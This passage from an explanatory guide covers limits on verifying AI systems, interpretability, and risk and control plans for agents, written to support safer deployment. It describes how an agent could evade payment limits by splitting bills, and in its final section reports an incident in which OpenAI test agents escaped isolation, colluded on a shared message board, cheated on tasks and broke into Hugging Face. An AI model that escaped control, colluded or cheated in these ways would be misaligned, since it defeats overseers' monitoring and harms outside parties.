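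Pérez-Acle also shows that prohibitions and duties fail in different ways. Someone who watches a program long enough will catch any breach of a prohibition, but can never prove that no breach will come. With a duty such as "every customer eventually gets an answer", watching can't establish a breach either, because a customer who has waited a year may still get an answer tomorrow. A drafter can fix much of this by adding a deadline, such as ten minutes, so that every breach shows up in the log.

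### What the theorem leaves open

The proof applies to a checker that handles every program, never makes a mistake and always gives an answer. It also assumes that programs can run forever and use unlimited memory. Dropping any one of these conditions can make checking possible.

A regulator usually has to judge one system, and the proof doesn't show that any particular pump agent is impossible to verify. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found that the obstacle was not typical and came from programs designed to defeat a checker. This is only mildly reassuring, because trained AI models are not random programs. Alfonseca and colleagues also make the stronger assumption that a superintelligence could run any program on inputs as complex as the state of the world. No procedure could decide which of such a machine's possible inputs lead to harm. An operator can avoid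 that difficulty by limiting the machine's inputs or running time.

Limiting the running time works because an ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of calculation for each input and then stops. Melo and colleagues note that the problem returns when someone puts the network in a loop, as in an agent that keeps acting until its own output ends the run. A maximum number of steps solves this, but the operator must enforce the same maximum in use because, as *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) explains, a dangerous program can waste time before it acts. For example, a check that covers only the first thousand steps will clear an agent that deletes the log on step 1,001.

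Developers can also design a system to be verifiable. Melo and colleagues suggest starting with components that engineers have proved safe and combining them only in ways that preserve the proof. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that such methods work for narrow programs like train scheduling, but consider them useless for superintelligence, because problems such as epidemics and poverty call for machines without those restrictions. This judgement about usefulness is not part of their theorem. A water company can run its pumps with a machine that cannot run every possible program.

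Finally, a regulator can let the checker return "don't know" and refuse every system that gets this result, much as medicines regulators keep a drug off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe enough. No unsafe system gets through, but some safe ones are bound to be refused. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* (2025) proves a result of this kind. Suppose the sceptic's program also stops if the checker returns "don't know". A checker that never makes mistakes can't return "safe" or "unsafe", so it must return "don't know", and the program then stops harmlessly. Anyone who trusts the checker can work out that the program is safe, but the checker can never confirm it.

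Pérez-Acle considers a gatekeeper that must admit some programs, must refuse others, and may admit or refuse the rest. Under suitable conditions, the gatekeeper can have a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and none that it must refuse. A law could create this discretion by giving developers a right to approval only for systems that follow certain verified designs.

No one can prove that a frontier model will never do a given harmful thing, so a rule that strictly required proof of safety would keep all frontier models off the market. A regulator who wants to allow these models has to accept evidence that harm is unlikely, or proof about the equipment and software around the model.

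### Finite questions with too many cases

A question about a language model with a limited input is decidable, since an assessor could in theory try every input. Models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. If a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the number of possible inputs of only 20 tokens, about one sentence, is:

50,000²⁰ ≈ 10⁹⁴

A 120-bit input has more than 10³⁶ possible values. A computer that had tried a billion billion of them every second since the beginning of the universe would not have finished, and real inputs can be thousands of times longer. No shortcut works in every case either. Pérez-Acle proves that, for programs with a time limit, a checker that is always right must sometimes do about as much work as running the program for the full limit.

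Engineers can sometimes use one calculation to prove a limit on a system's output for infinitely many inputs, without testing any of them. The single unit described earlier has weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −1. If each input can be any number from 0 to 1, the sum is at most 2 − 0 − 1 = 1 and at least 0 − 1 − 1 = −2. The unit outputs zero for negative sums, so its output always lies between 0 and 1.

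The method becomes less precise in larger networks. Suppose two units always produce the same number, somewhere between 0 and 1, and a later unit subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but calculating each unit's range separately shows only that it lies between −1 and 1. Over many layers, these ranges can grow too wide to prove anything useful. Verification software can narrow them by checking the on and off cases of each unit separately, but 300 units have about 10⁹⁰ combinations.

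### Circuits that are hard to find

Explaining a network involves a similarly large number of possibilities. Mechanistic interpretability researchers look for circuits, sets of neurons that reproduce some behaviour when the rest of the network is switched off. An assessor would prefer the smallest circuit because it is the easiest to read, but even a network of 300 neurons has about 10⁹⁰ possible sets.

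*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) proves that many versions of the search for circuits are "NP-hard". If a widely believed mathematical conjecture is true, no method, even one that avoids trying every candidate, can solve every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the network's size. The search remains hard in networks with few layers. For several versions, no efficient method can guarantee even a circuit close to the smallest size.

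Finding a small circuit that matches the network on every input is even harder than finding one that matches it on a single input. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why some circuits look right on a test dataset and fail elsewhere. A developer who has shown that a circuit matches the network on a thousand prompts therefore shouldn't claim to have explained the behaviour in general.

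These results cover the worst case for multi-layer perceptrons, a simple kind of network that also forms part of most language models. Adolfi and colleagues say that trained networks might have some structure that makes their circuits easier to find, but that the evidence so far is against it.

They also identify an easier task, which is to find a circuit, not necessarily the smallest, that reproduces a given output and contains at least one neuron it can't do without. A researcher lists the neurons in any order and switches on only the first half. If the output is still right, she tries the first quarter, and if it is wrong, the first three-quarters. She keeps halving the gap until she finds a point where adding one neuron changes the output from wrong to right. For a million neurons this takes about 20 tests. The circuit may include many neurons that do nothing useful, so it is a starting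 point for investigation, not an account of the model's "reasoning logic".

Researchers can also prove that a circuit stays accurate across a range of inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses verification software to try to prove that the outputs of the circuit and the whole network never differ by more than a set amount on any input close to the chosen examples. In its experiments on image-recognition networks, very small changes to an image could make circuits found by ordinary sampling methods inaccurate. The proofs cover only images close to the chosen ones, and the networks are tiny compared with a frontier language model.

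### Several explanations that fit equally well

An explanation of this kind has to identify both the method a network uses and the parts that carry it out. The evidence may determine neither, as in a toy example from Hadad and colleagues. Their network has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and six parts. Its output is 1 if an odd number of the parts are 1, and 0 otherwise.

| Inputs (first, second) | Part 1 | Parts 2 and 3 | Parts 4 and 5 | Part 6 | Output |
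|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The network's output always equals its second input. One explanation is that part 1 copies the second input. Another is that part 2 copies the first input, part 4 detects whether the two inputs differ, and the network computes the second input from those two results. Each explanation reproduces the output in all four cases and fails if any of its parts is removed, but the two share no parts.

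Intervening doesn't settle the matter here, because flipping any one of the six parts between 0 and 1 changes the output. The experiment is therefore equal evidence that each part is involved. An assessor might prefer part 1 alone because it is simpler, but that preference isn't evidence about the network. Researchers who exhaustively searched very small trained networks report the same problem. They found many circuits that reproduced a network's behaviour, and single circuits that had several interpretations.

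A good fit doesn't prove that an explanation is the only correct one. This is a problem for the accuracy condition in China's clause 4.1.1(a), which assumes that there is always one right description of the process. A drafter could instead require an explanation to predict the effects of specified changes, and require the developer to report any rival explanation that predicts them equally well. If two explanations predict the same effects for everything an engineer might do, she doesn't need to choose between them. If one implies that the agent will ignore a broken sensor and the other doesn't, she should disconnect the sensor in a drill to check whether the agent ignores it.

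### What input scores cannot reveal

Shapley values and some other popular methods score how much each input contributed to a decision. The scores add up to the difference between that decision and a baseline, such as the result for a typical applicant. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this property can make the scores useless for predicting what would happen if an input changed, which is a common use of them.

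Suppose a baseline applicant has no credit cards and scores 50, and an otherwise identical applicant has three cards and scores 70. The cards get a contribution of +20 because nothing else differs. Two very different models could produce this result:

| Credit cards | Score, model A | Score, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 65 | 75 |
| 3 | 70 | 70 |
| 4 | 75 | 65 |

The applicant should get a fourth card under model A and cancel one under model B, but the explanation is the same in both cases, so she can do no better than guess. A contribution of zero can be equally misleading, since the model may still react sharply to small changes.

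Bilodeau and colleagues assume that the model could have almost any shape, which is reasonable for a neural network. The result doesn't apply to simple models that only add up weighted inputs. They also found that the methods could fail in practice, on eight standard datasets. Their remedy is to run the model on the changed inputs. The bank can run the application again with two cards and with four, and give the applicant both scores. This takes many runs if she wants to know about many combinations of changes, but a bank can answer most practical questions with a few.

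Rankings of inputs have a related problem when two inputs carry nearly the same information. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can then be faithful, stable and complete. For example, if two pressure sensors are on the same pipe, one trained model may rely on sensor A and a retrained model of equal accuracy on sensor B. Keeping the sensors in the same order after retraining would misdescribe at least one of the models, and changing their order would make the ranking unstable. The supplier can instead give up completeness by reporting that the sensors are tied.

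### Predicting a more capable agent

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argued in 2020 that nobody can consistently predict the exact actions of a more intelligent agent, even if they know its goals. For example, if you could always predict the next move of a chess program that plays better than you, you could play that move yourself. You would then be as good as the program, which contradicts the assumption that it plays better.

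The argument assumes that the predictor relies on thought alone. Someone with a copy of the program can learn its next move by running the copy, provided the program doesn't choose at random, without getting any better at chess. The conclusion also applies only to predicting every move. Many individual moves are easy to predict, and even a beginner can foresee that a strong program will recapture its opponent's queen. Capability and unpredictability are different, since a player who picks moves at random is weak but very hard to predict.

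We can predict that the program will beat the beginner, even though its other moves may be unpredictable. This forecast depends on knowing that the program is trying to win, and developers know much less about what an AI agent will try to do in a new situation. If the pump agent has learned to pursue low energy bills at the expense of everything else, greater ability makes it more likely to achieve them. Reliable forecasts of outcomes therefore require good evidence about the agent's aims.

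Limits on an agent can be predictable even when nobody knows the agent's aims. Tournament software will reject a chess program's illegal move however well the program plays. A mechanical relief valve that opens at 6 bar will protect the pipes whatever the agent controlling the pump does. This holds only if the agent can't alter the limit. It can't reach a mechanical valve, but it might be able to change a setting stored on the same computer network, and a more capable agent is more likely to find a way. A company should therefore find out what its agent can reach before relying on any limit.

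### Long explanations, changing models and crowds of agents

One practical obstacle is that a correct explanation may be too long for anyone to check. If a developer describes a model with a million features and gives each one a short label, checking a label against an example might take ten seconds. One person would then need about 2,800 hours to check the whole list, which is more than a year of full-time work. The features also affect each other, and a million features form about 500 billion pairs. Checking the pairs at the same speed would take around 160,000 years without a break.

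An assessor can check a sample instead. If she checks 300 labels chosen at random and finds no mistakes, the rule of three suggests that up to about 1% of the labels, or 10,000, may still be wrong. Computers can reliably check very long mathematical proofs, so a developer could also offer a proof that no person has read in full. Someone must still read the statement it proves, because a correct proof that the agent never closes valve 12 does not rule out cutting off the hospital if closing valve 13 would also do so.

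Systems also change after they are assessed. An assessment applies to the model examined, and the developer may retrain that model a month later. People who download an open-weight model can retrain it themselves and remove its safeguards. The operator can record a digital fingerprint of the assessed file and require a new assessment when the fingerprint changes. The fingerprint does not detect changes outside the file, such as new tools, edited instructions, or notes that the agent keeps from one night to the next. These can change the agent's behavior even though its weights are identical. A proof about the relief valve, by contrast, still holds after any change to the model.

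Agents can also cause problems together that none would cause alone. Suppose 50 water companies each have an agent that starts the pumps when electricity is cheap. When the price falls, all 50 start at once. The surge pushes the price up, so they all stop, the price falls, and they start again. Each agent may have passed its tests, because the tests used prices that didn't react to what the agent did. Testing every combination is infeasible, since 50 agents with only ten possible states each have 10⁵⁰ possible combinations of states.

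Simulations with many copies of the agents could reveal this kind of cycle, but only if they include the electricity market. Limits are again easier to establish than behaviour, because the limits for each company can be added together. If every company's equipment prevents its power use from changing by more than 0.1 megawatts a minute, all 50 together can't change it by more than 5 megawatts a minute. The grid operator can plan for that without understanding any of the agents. Harms like the spread of a false message from agent to agent can't be added up so simply, and methods for assessing groups of agents are less developed than those for single agents.

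### Models simple enough to read

Developers can get around many of these limits by avoiding opaque models. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that they should stop explaining black boxes for high-stakes decisions and use models that people can read. She reasoned that an explanation that always matched a black box would amount to the same model, making the black box unnecessary, while any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. Her best-known example is a short list of rules, based on age, sex and previous offences, that was about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial tool used in American courts, at predicting whether people would be arrested again.

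Nobody has to search a readable model for a circuit or choose between rival explanations of it. An applicant who wants to know the effect of cancelling a card can follow the rules herself. Rudin's proposal is practical today for decisions based on a table of meaningful facts, such as those about loans and some medical risks, and a regulator could reasonably ask a company to show that a readable model is not good enough before using an opaque one.

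Size still limits readability, however. A decision tree, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions, is easy to read with five questions, but one with 30 questions on each path can have a billion endings. Language is also harder to handle than a loan application, because a single token means little without context. No one has publicly shown a readable model with general abilities close to those of a frontier model.

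A company could still combine a language model with a short rule. The model might read maintenance reports and suggest what to do, while the rule decides whether to close a valve, for example only if both sensors read below 2.5 bar and the flow is at least double its usual figure. An engineer can understand and predict the rule completely. But if the rule makes an exception for sensors that the language model has reported as faulty, part of the decision is opaque again.

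### Guarantees with numbers attached

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a more ambitious approach called "guaranteed safe AI", which has three components. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The result can be a number, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm.

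For the pump agent, the world model could be equations for water flow and estimates of how often pipes burst and sensors fail. The specification could be that pressure at the hospital never falls below 2 bar. The verifier might then prove that the chance of pressure falling below that level is less than 1 in 100,000 a year.

That guarantee is only as good as the world model. Suppose the engineers think there is a 1 in 100 chance that the equations leave out something important, such as a forgotten connection between two mains. The most they can then claim is:

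chance of a breach ≤ 1/100,000 + 1/100 ≈ 1%

Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the model of the water system, so a more rigorous proof about the agent would barely change the total. Surveying the pipes would help more. The engineers learned this by using the method, and they might not have learned it from a long run of successful tests.

The specification may be harder to write than the world model. Pressure is easy to define, but nobody has a precise definition of harm that covers everything a general-purpose assistant might say to a user, or a world model that predicts what the user will do next. Supporters of the approach hope that AI systems will help write the models and proofs. People would then have to check a great deal of AI-written work, which brings back the problem of explanations that are too long to read.

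No frontier model has a guarantee of this kind for its general behaviour, and verification software can't yet handle networks of that size. A company can come closer by putting a small, verified program between the model and the equipment. Melo and colleagues describe such a filter, which passes on the model's output if it meets a stated test and otherwise substitutes a harmless one. At the water company, the filter could calculate the effect of each command on pressure and replace any dangerous command with "no change". The proof would then cover a few hundred lines of ordinary code and would hold for any model behind the filter. But "no change" may be unsafe while a main is bursting, and the filter can't stop the agent from giving the engineer a false reason for a command that passes the test.

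## Writing the risk assessment and the control plan

A filter between an agent and the equipment it controls will block some dangerous commands, but someone still has to decide what dangers remain, whether they are acceptable, and who will step in if that judgement is wrong. A risk assessment records what harm a system could do, how likely the harm is, and how sure the assessor is. A control plan names the people who may direct or stop the system, how they will do it, and the signals they must act on. The two documents depend on each other because a risk is often acceptable only if somebody can stop the system in time.

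Suppose a company wants an AI agent to pay suppliers and refund customers, making about 20,000 payments a day. The company expects about 100 of these payments to be harmful because the agent pays the wrong person, the wrong amount, the same bill twice, or a fraudster. A separate program flags suspicious payments for staff to review.

### Describing the system and finding its hazards

The assessor first writes down which model and version the agent uses, its instructions, and every tool, account and file it can reach. She also has to decide what counts as part of the system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a factory where human inspectors check the products of an automated line. A manager can treat the line and the inspectors as two systems or as one. For the payments company, this choice changes the main figure in the assessment. The agent alone makes 100 harmful payments a day,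 while the agent, flagging program and reviewers together might let only 10 through. The company can use the smaller figure if its assessment also covers tired reviewers and faults in the flagging program.

The company should permit only uses that the evidence supports. If assessors have forecast the agent's behaviour only on invoices from existing suppliers, the company should let it pay those invoices and leave refunds to staff until someone has tested the agent on refunds.

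To find hazards, the assessor goes through the agent's permissions and asks what would happen if it used each one wrongly, too often, too late or not at all. She then reads the records of past errors and near misses. Good interpretability evidence helps because the cause of an error affects how many times it could recur. Suppose the agent paid 12 bills twice during a trial. If it misread 12 invoice numbers, such errors will probably stay rare. If it paid again because the bank's confirmation arrived late, it could duplicate thousands of payments on a day when the bank's computers are slow. If the records don't show which happened, she should plan for thousands of duplicate payments.

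### Setting the risk level

Version 2.0 of China's framework grades an AI system's risk by the setting where it is used, its level of intelligence, and the scale of its use. SESEC lists the framework's five risk levels as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious, and adds that TC260 is preparing a national standard on classifying and grading AI applications.

The payments agent would rate highly for setting, because it moves money, and for scale, because it could repeat one mistake thousands of times in a day. A more intelligent agent makes fewer simple errors but is more likely to find a way around a limit. An assessor shouldn't average the ratings for setting, scale and intelligence, since a script with no intelligence could empty the company's bank account if it had full access. It is safer to start from the highest rating and justify any reduction in writing.

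OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) grades models by what they can do instead of how people use them. It has two levels: High, for capabilities that could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical, for those that could create new routes. A system that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. The payments company could likewise attach duties to its own levels, for example by requiring that staff be able to stop any system graded "major" within six minutes.

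OpenAI formally tracks only risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. In 2025, it decided that long-range autonomy and the undermining of safeguards did not yet meet these criteria, and put them in a separate research category. Both played a part in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its risk framework by August 2026. An assessor should therefore include hazards that nobody can measure yet, and give them a higher level until better evidence justifies a lower one.

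### Stating the evidence and its uncertainty

The company tests its flagging program on a typical day's payments. The program flags 400 of the 20,000 payments, including 90 of the 100 harmful ones. It therefore misses 10 harmful payments and raises 310 false alarms. At three minutes each, the 400 reviews take 20 hours, or roughly a day's work for three people.

The catch rate of 90% is an estimate. Catching 90 out of 100 is consistent with a true rate from about 83% to 94%, so the company should prepare for up to 17 missed payments a day. The test may also have been easier than real work, for example if the fraud cases came from last year. The assessment should state the source, date and size of every test, and whether the agent could have recognised it as a test.

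Once the agent is in use, reviewers can count the false alarms, but the misses are hard to find. Only 10 of the 19,600 unflagged payments are harmful, so a reviewer who checked 300 of them at random would find none on about six days out of seven. The company could instead plant harmful test payments, which the bank will never carry out, and count how many the program flags. This test covers only the kinds of harm that somebody thought to plant, so the company also needs to investigate complaints and compare its payments with its bills.

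Reviewers will work faster if they can trust the agent's stated reason for each payment. If the stated reasons often don't match the logs, reviewers should ignore the reasons and check the invoice and bank details directly. If that takes five minutes per payment instead of three, the daily workload rises from 20 hours to 33.

### Choosing controls

All these figures assume that a flagged payment waits until someone has reviewed it. If the agent pays at once and staff review the flags later, all 100 harmful payments go out, and the flags only help staff decide which payments to try to recover.

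The company could flag more payments to catch more of the harmful ones. Suppose 2,000 flags a day would catch 97 harmful payments instead of 90. Reviews would then take 100 hours, 80 more than before, to stop seven more payments. Size limits, delays and reversible payment methods can achieve more with less work.

To see their effect, suppose that 90 of the 100 harmful payments average £400, the other 10 average £20,000, and the program misses one in ten of each group. Each row of the table adds a control to those above it. The first row leaves out any money that staff recover later.

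| Control | Harmful payments not stopped or reversed | Daily loss | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay at once, review flags later | 100 | £236,000 | 20 hours |
| Hold flagged payments until reviewed | 10 | £23,600 | 20 hours |
| Require approval above £10,000 | 9 | £3,600 | 28 hours |
| Hold payments to new recipients for a day | 6 | £2,400 | 28 hours |
| Use payment methods that the bank can reverse | 2 | £800 | 28 hours |

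The size limit stops only one more harmful payment but cuts the loss by 85%. It adds eight hours of review because 200 payments a day exceed £10,000 and the program already flags only 40 of them. The one-day hold gives managers time to read a list of new recipients. The table is based on the assumptions that managers recognise three of the nine remaining harmful payments and that staff discover four of the last six in time to reverse them. The company should test both assumptions in a trial before relying on them. It should also count the managers' time and the annoyance to new suppliers, which the table omits.

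These controls don't require anyone to know how the agent reasons, so they suit a company with weak interpretability evidence. But the agent could split a £40,000 bill into five payments of £8,000, perhaps only because it has learned that smaller payments go through faster. The limit should therefore apply to the total each recipient gets in a day, and the bank should enforce it so that the agent can't change it.

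An average day is also a poor guide to the worst one. If the agent works around the clock, it makes about 830 payments an hour. If a fault made all of them harmful and the flagging program missed every one, the most the company could lose would be:

830 payments an hour × £10,000 × 1 hour to stop the agent = £8.3 million

If the company could stop the agent within six minutes, the maximum would fall to £830,000. A £1,000 payment limit would have the same effect without a faster stop, but would send far more payments to the reviewers. Predictability evidence can justify a higher limit for suppliers whose bills hardly vary. The company should keep the limit low where forecasts are poor.

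### Signals, authority and stopping

People under pressure tend to wait for more information, so a control plan should attach a number, an action and a responsible person to each signal. The payments company employs five reviewers, who can handle 700 payments a day between them. Part of its plan might look like this:

| Signal | Action | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| Agent attempts something outside its permissions | Stop the agent | Automatic |
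| Nobody acknowledges an urgent alert within five minutes | Stop the agent | Automatic |
| More than 700 payments need review in a day | Slow the agent until the queue clears | Duty payments manager |
| Program flags fewer than 24 of the last 30 planted payments | Send every payment to a new recipient for approval | Duty payments manager |
| Staff can't explain a harmful payment within a day | Remove the permission that the agent used | Head of payments |

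Some of these actions will be unnecessary. A program that still catches 90% of harmful payments would flag fewer than 24 of 30 by chance in about one of every forty checks. The company can accept that if the action causes little disruption, but it needs stronger evidence before a signal shuts down all payments.

OpenAI adopted a similar rule after the Hugging Face incident. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI uses probes to flag possible problems, and automated investigators then examine the model's actions and available reasoning. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing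 needed to run the models it covers.

OpenAI has also built a central stop mechanism called Control Room, which IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* says can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of the order. It doesn't depend on each research task having its own shutdown procedure. That speed helps little if people take an hour to give the order, because the payments agent would make another 830 payments in that time. A company with a fast stop mechanism should therefore look for delays in its alerts and decisions.

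The plan should name the person on each shift who can stop the agent without asking permission, and a deputy. For high-risk systems, Article 14 of the EU's AI Act already requires that someone be able to do this. The person on duty shouldn't have to diagnose the problem before stopping the agent. Someone else should approve a restart, and they need to know what caused the problem, because otherwise it may recur. If nobody can find the cause, the company should restart the agent only with fewer permissions or lower limits.

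Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* lists technical measures in version 2.0 of the Chinese framework, including kill switches, logging during operation and a way to return to an earlier version. The framework's human control system leaves the final decision to people at critical stages. For the payments agent, these might be adding a recipient, changing someone's bank details and raising a limit. A kill switch alone would control these steps poorly, because staff would have to stop 20,000 payments to prevent one.

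### Planning for changes

The assessment covers one version of the agent, and the company will want to change the agent. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a useful model for handling such changes. When a maker applies to sell an AI-enabled device, it can submit a predetermined change control plan. Under the FDA's 2024 guidance, the maker describes its intended changes, explains how it will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the agreed procedure and the device keeps its intended use.

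The payments company could agree in advance that its staff may retrain the flagging program on new kinds of fraud, provided the new version catches at least as many planted payments as the old one and raises no more than 350 false alarms a day. Letting the agent pay in a new currency or change a supplier's bank details would still need a new assessment.

Replacing the underlying model is harder to plan for, because even its developer may not know what else has changed. The shelved GPT-6.1 Astra was named like a routine upgrade, but it behaved worse than GPT-6 Astra in some respects. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, OpenAI hoped to train future GPT-6 models from the same base. A shared name or base is therefore weak evidence that two models will behave alike.

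Before switching models, the company should compare forecasts for the old and new versions on the same payments and repeat its tests of whether stated reasons match the logs. If it can't, it should treat the new version as a new system and start with low limits. Its contract should require the supplier to announce changes and to keep the old version available so the company can switch back.

### Making a safety case and signing off the remaining risk

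The assessor can bring the evidence together in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Engineers have long written safety cases for hazardous industries. A safety case must explain why the test results support its conclusion, so the results alone are not enough. Someone also has to decide what level of risk is acceptable. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) equates "safe enough" with posing no unacceptable risk, which leaves that decision open.

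The payments company might claim that it will lose no more than £2,000 on an average day and no more than £1 million from a single fault. The first claim depends on the flagging program's catch rate, the reviewers' care and the bank's ability to reverse payments. The second depends on the bank enforcing the £10,000 limit and on staff stopping the agent within six minutes. A critic can then challenge each point separately, for example by asking when anyone last timed how long it takes to stop the agent.

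*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four arguments for believing that an AI system won't cause a catastrophe. A developer could argue that the system is unable to cause one, that controls would prevent one, that the system is trustworthy even though it could cause one, or that credible AI advisers consider it safe. The payments company can't claim that its agent is unable to make harmful payments, because the agent's job is to make payments. The company would need much better evidence of how the agent reasons, and of how it behaves outside tests, to argue that it is trustworthy. The company could ask another AI system for advice, but would then need evidence that the adviser is reliable. Its safety case therefore has to rest mainly on controls.

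OpenAI takes a similar approach during training. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company relies heavily on isolation and monitoring while it is unsure how a model will behave, and more on the model's own good behaviour as it gives the model wider access. It requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and again before release. This order is sensible, but evidence of good behaviour has to improve by the time outsiders depend on it.

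OpenAI went further in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026. It proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model's successful actions. Ideally this documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" because new abilities make it harder to argue for the safety of AI systems than for that of aircraft or nuclear plants.

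The documentation would cover the model's training, its isolation and live monitoring. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese press account, someone outside the group that wrote the safety case would look for weaknesses in it and write a dissent report, and the training team would have to respond. Senior reviewers, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, would each have a veto. An urgent alert that nobody acknowledged in time would pause the run automatically, and a newly discovered weakness that undermined the safety case would trigger a plan to pause all affected runs. A run's leaders would answer for its safety in their performance reviews.

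The dissent report seems the easiest part to copy, since even a small company can ask one employee to argue against a launch. The vetoes are useful only if executives are willing to use them when doing so would disrupt their own company's schedule. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not the use of models inside or outside the company. The guidelines do limit how often a model may recognise that it is being tested before the developer must block the run, so that decision depends directly on the quality of the predictability evidence.

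On 30 November, OpenAI proposed that all leading developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building models beyond agreed thresholds. The first threshold would concern whether a developer can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Under such a rule, poor interpretability could halt development, whereas most current frameworks let a developer compensate for it with other safeguards.

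Finally, a named executive at the payments company accepts the remaining risk in writing. She should not be the manager whose bonus depends on the launch. Her written acceptance should state the expected loss, the worst case, the weakest evidence and the date when her approval expires. It should also state who would bear the harm, because a customer whose refund goes to a stranger suffers even if the loss looks small in the company's accounts. If the evidence is too weak to support the claims, she can approve 200 payments a day for a month instead of 20,000 a day indefinitely.

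### How plans fail

Reviewers can start approving payments out of habit, because more than three-quarters of the flagged payments are false alarms and "approve" is usually the right choice. Suppose tired reviewers begin to approve one in five of the harmful payments they see. If the company relies only on holding flagged payments, another 18 harmful payments will get through, raising the total from 10 to 28. Restoring the reviewers' attention would stop those 18, while a better program that flagged 95 harmful payments would stop only four more if the reviewers stayed tired.

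Approval fatigue can also get worse as the agent improves. If it made only 10 harmful payments a day, reviewers would see about nine of them among roughly 320 flags, or one in 35. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in 1983 that people monitoring industrial automation struggle to stay alert for events that rarely happen. The company can add planted payments to the queue to measure how many its reviewers catch, limit how long each person reviews without a break, and ask reviewers to record which fact they checked.

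The company can also require fewer approvals. Staff could not approve all 20,000 daily payments, which would take 1,000 hours. With graduated autonomy, they start by approving every payment in a small trial, then let the agent act alone on the kinds of payment it has handled safely. If they approve 3,000 small payments to established suppliers and find none harmful, the rule of three puts the harmful share of such payments below about 0.1%, and the agent could make them without approval. Staff would go back to approving them if a signal in the plan suggested that the agent's behaviour had changed. Manheim and Homewood think variable autonomy of this kind could be useful where people can understand the situation and exercise real judgement quickly enough.

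Stop mechanisms often fail for ordinary reasons. The password may have expired, the only manager with authority may be on a plane, or the bank may keep processing 3,000 queued payments after the agent stops. The company should rehearse a stop without warning, time it from the first signal to the last payment, and use that time in its worst-case calculation. It should also rehearse the work that follows. Staff can't make 20,000 payments by hand, so they need to know in advance which to make first, such as refunds to people in hardship.

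Agents also tend to have permissions that nobody tested. The agent's tests might cover only payments to existing suppliers, while its login, copied from an experienced clerk's, also lets it add suppliers and change their bank details. The agent may work without trouble for months before an odd invoice leads it to use one of the untested permissions. The flagging program might not flag the payment, because it would go to a supplier with a familiar name. The company should compare the list of permissions with the list of tests before launch and after every update, and remove any permission without a matching test.

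### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their isolation during internal cybersecurity tests and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which should have been unable to communicate, sent more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, looking for ways to cheat on the test.

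OpenAI's choice of safeguards implies that it expected the isolation to hold. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that it had not extended the protections on its public products to all its internal tests. Switching some of them off made sense, because a filter that blocks attacks would prevent testers from measuring how well a model can attack. A monitor that only reads the model's reasoning wouldn't interfere with that measurement. OpenAI already used such monitors on many training runs, but not on these tests.

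OpenAI also seems to have assumed that the agents would work separately, so that the danger from thousands of agents would be much like the danger from one. But the agents shared discoveries and divided up the work, and some took risks with their own tasks to gain information for the others. Assessing each agent alone would have missed this cooperation, just as testing 50 water companies' pump agents separately would miss their combined effect.

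Another assumption was that agents would give up on tasks they couldn't do. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. OpenAI could have used its own records to predict which tasks would probably go unsolved. It had less basis for predicting what the agents would do when they couldn't solve a task, and this uncertainty was a reason to monitor them or give them a safe way to stop.

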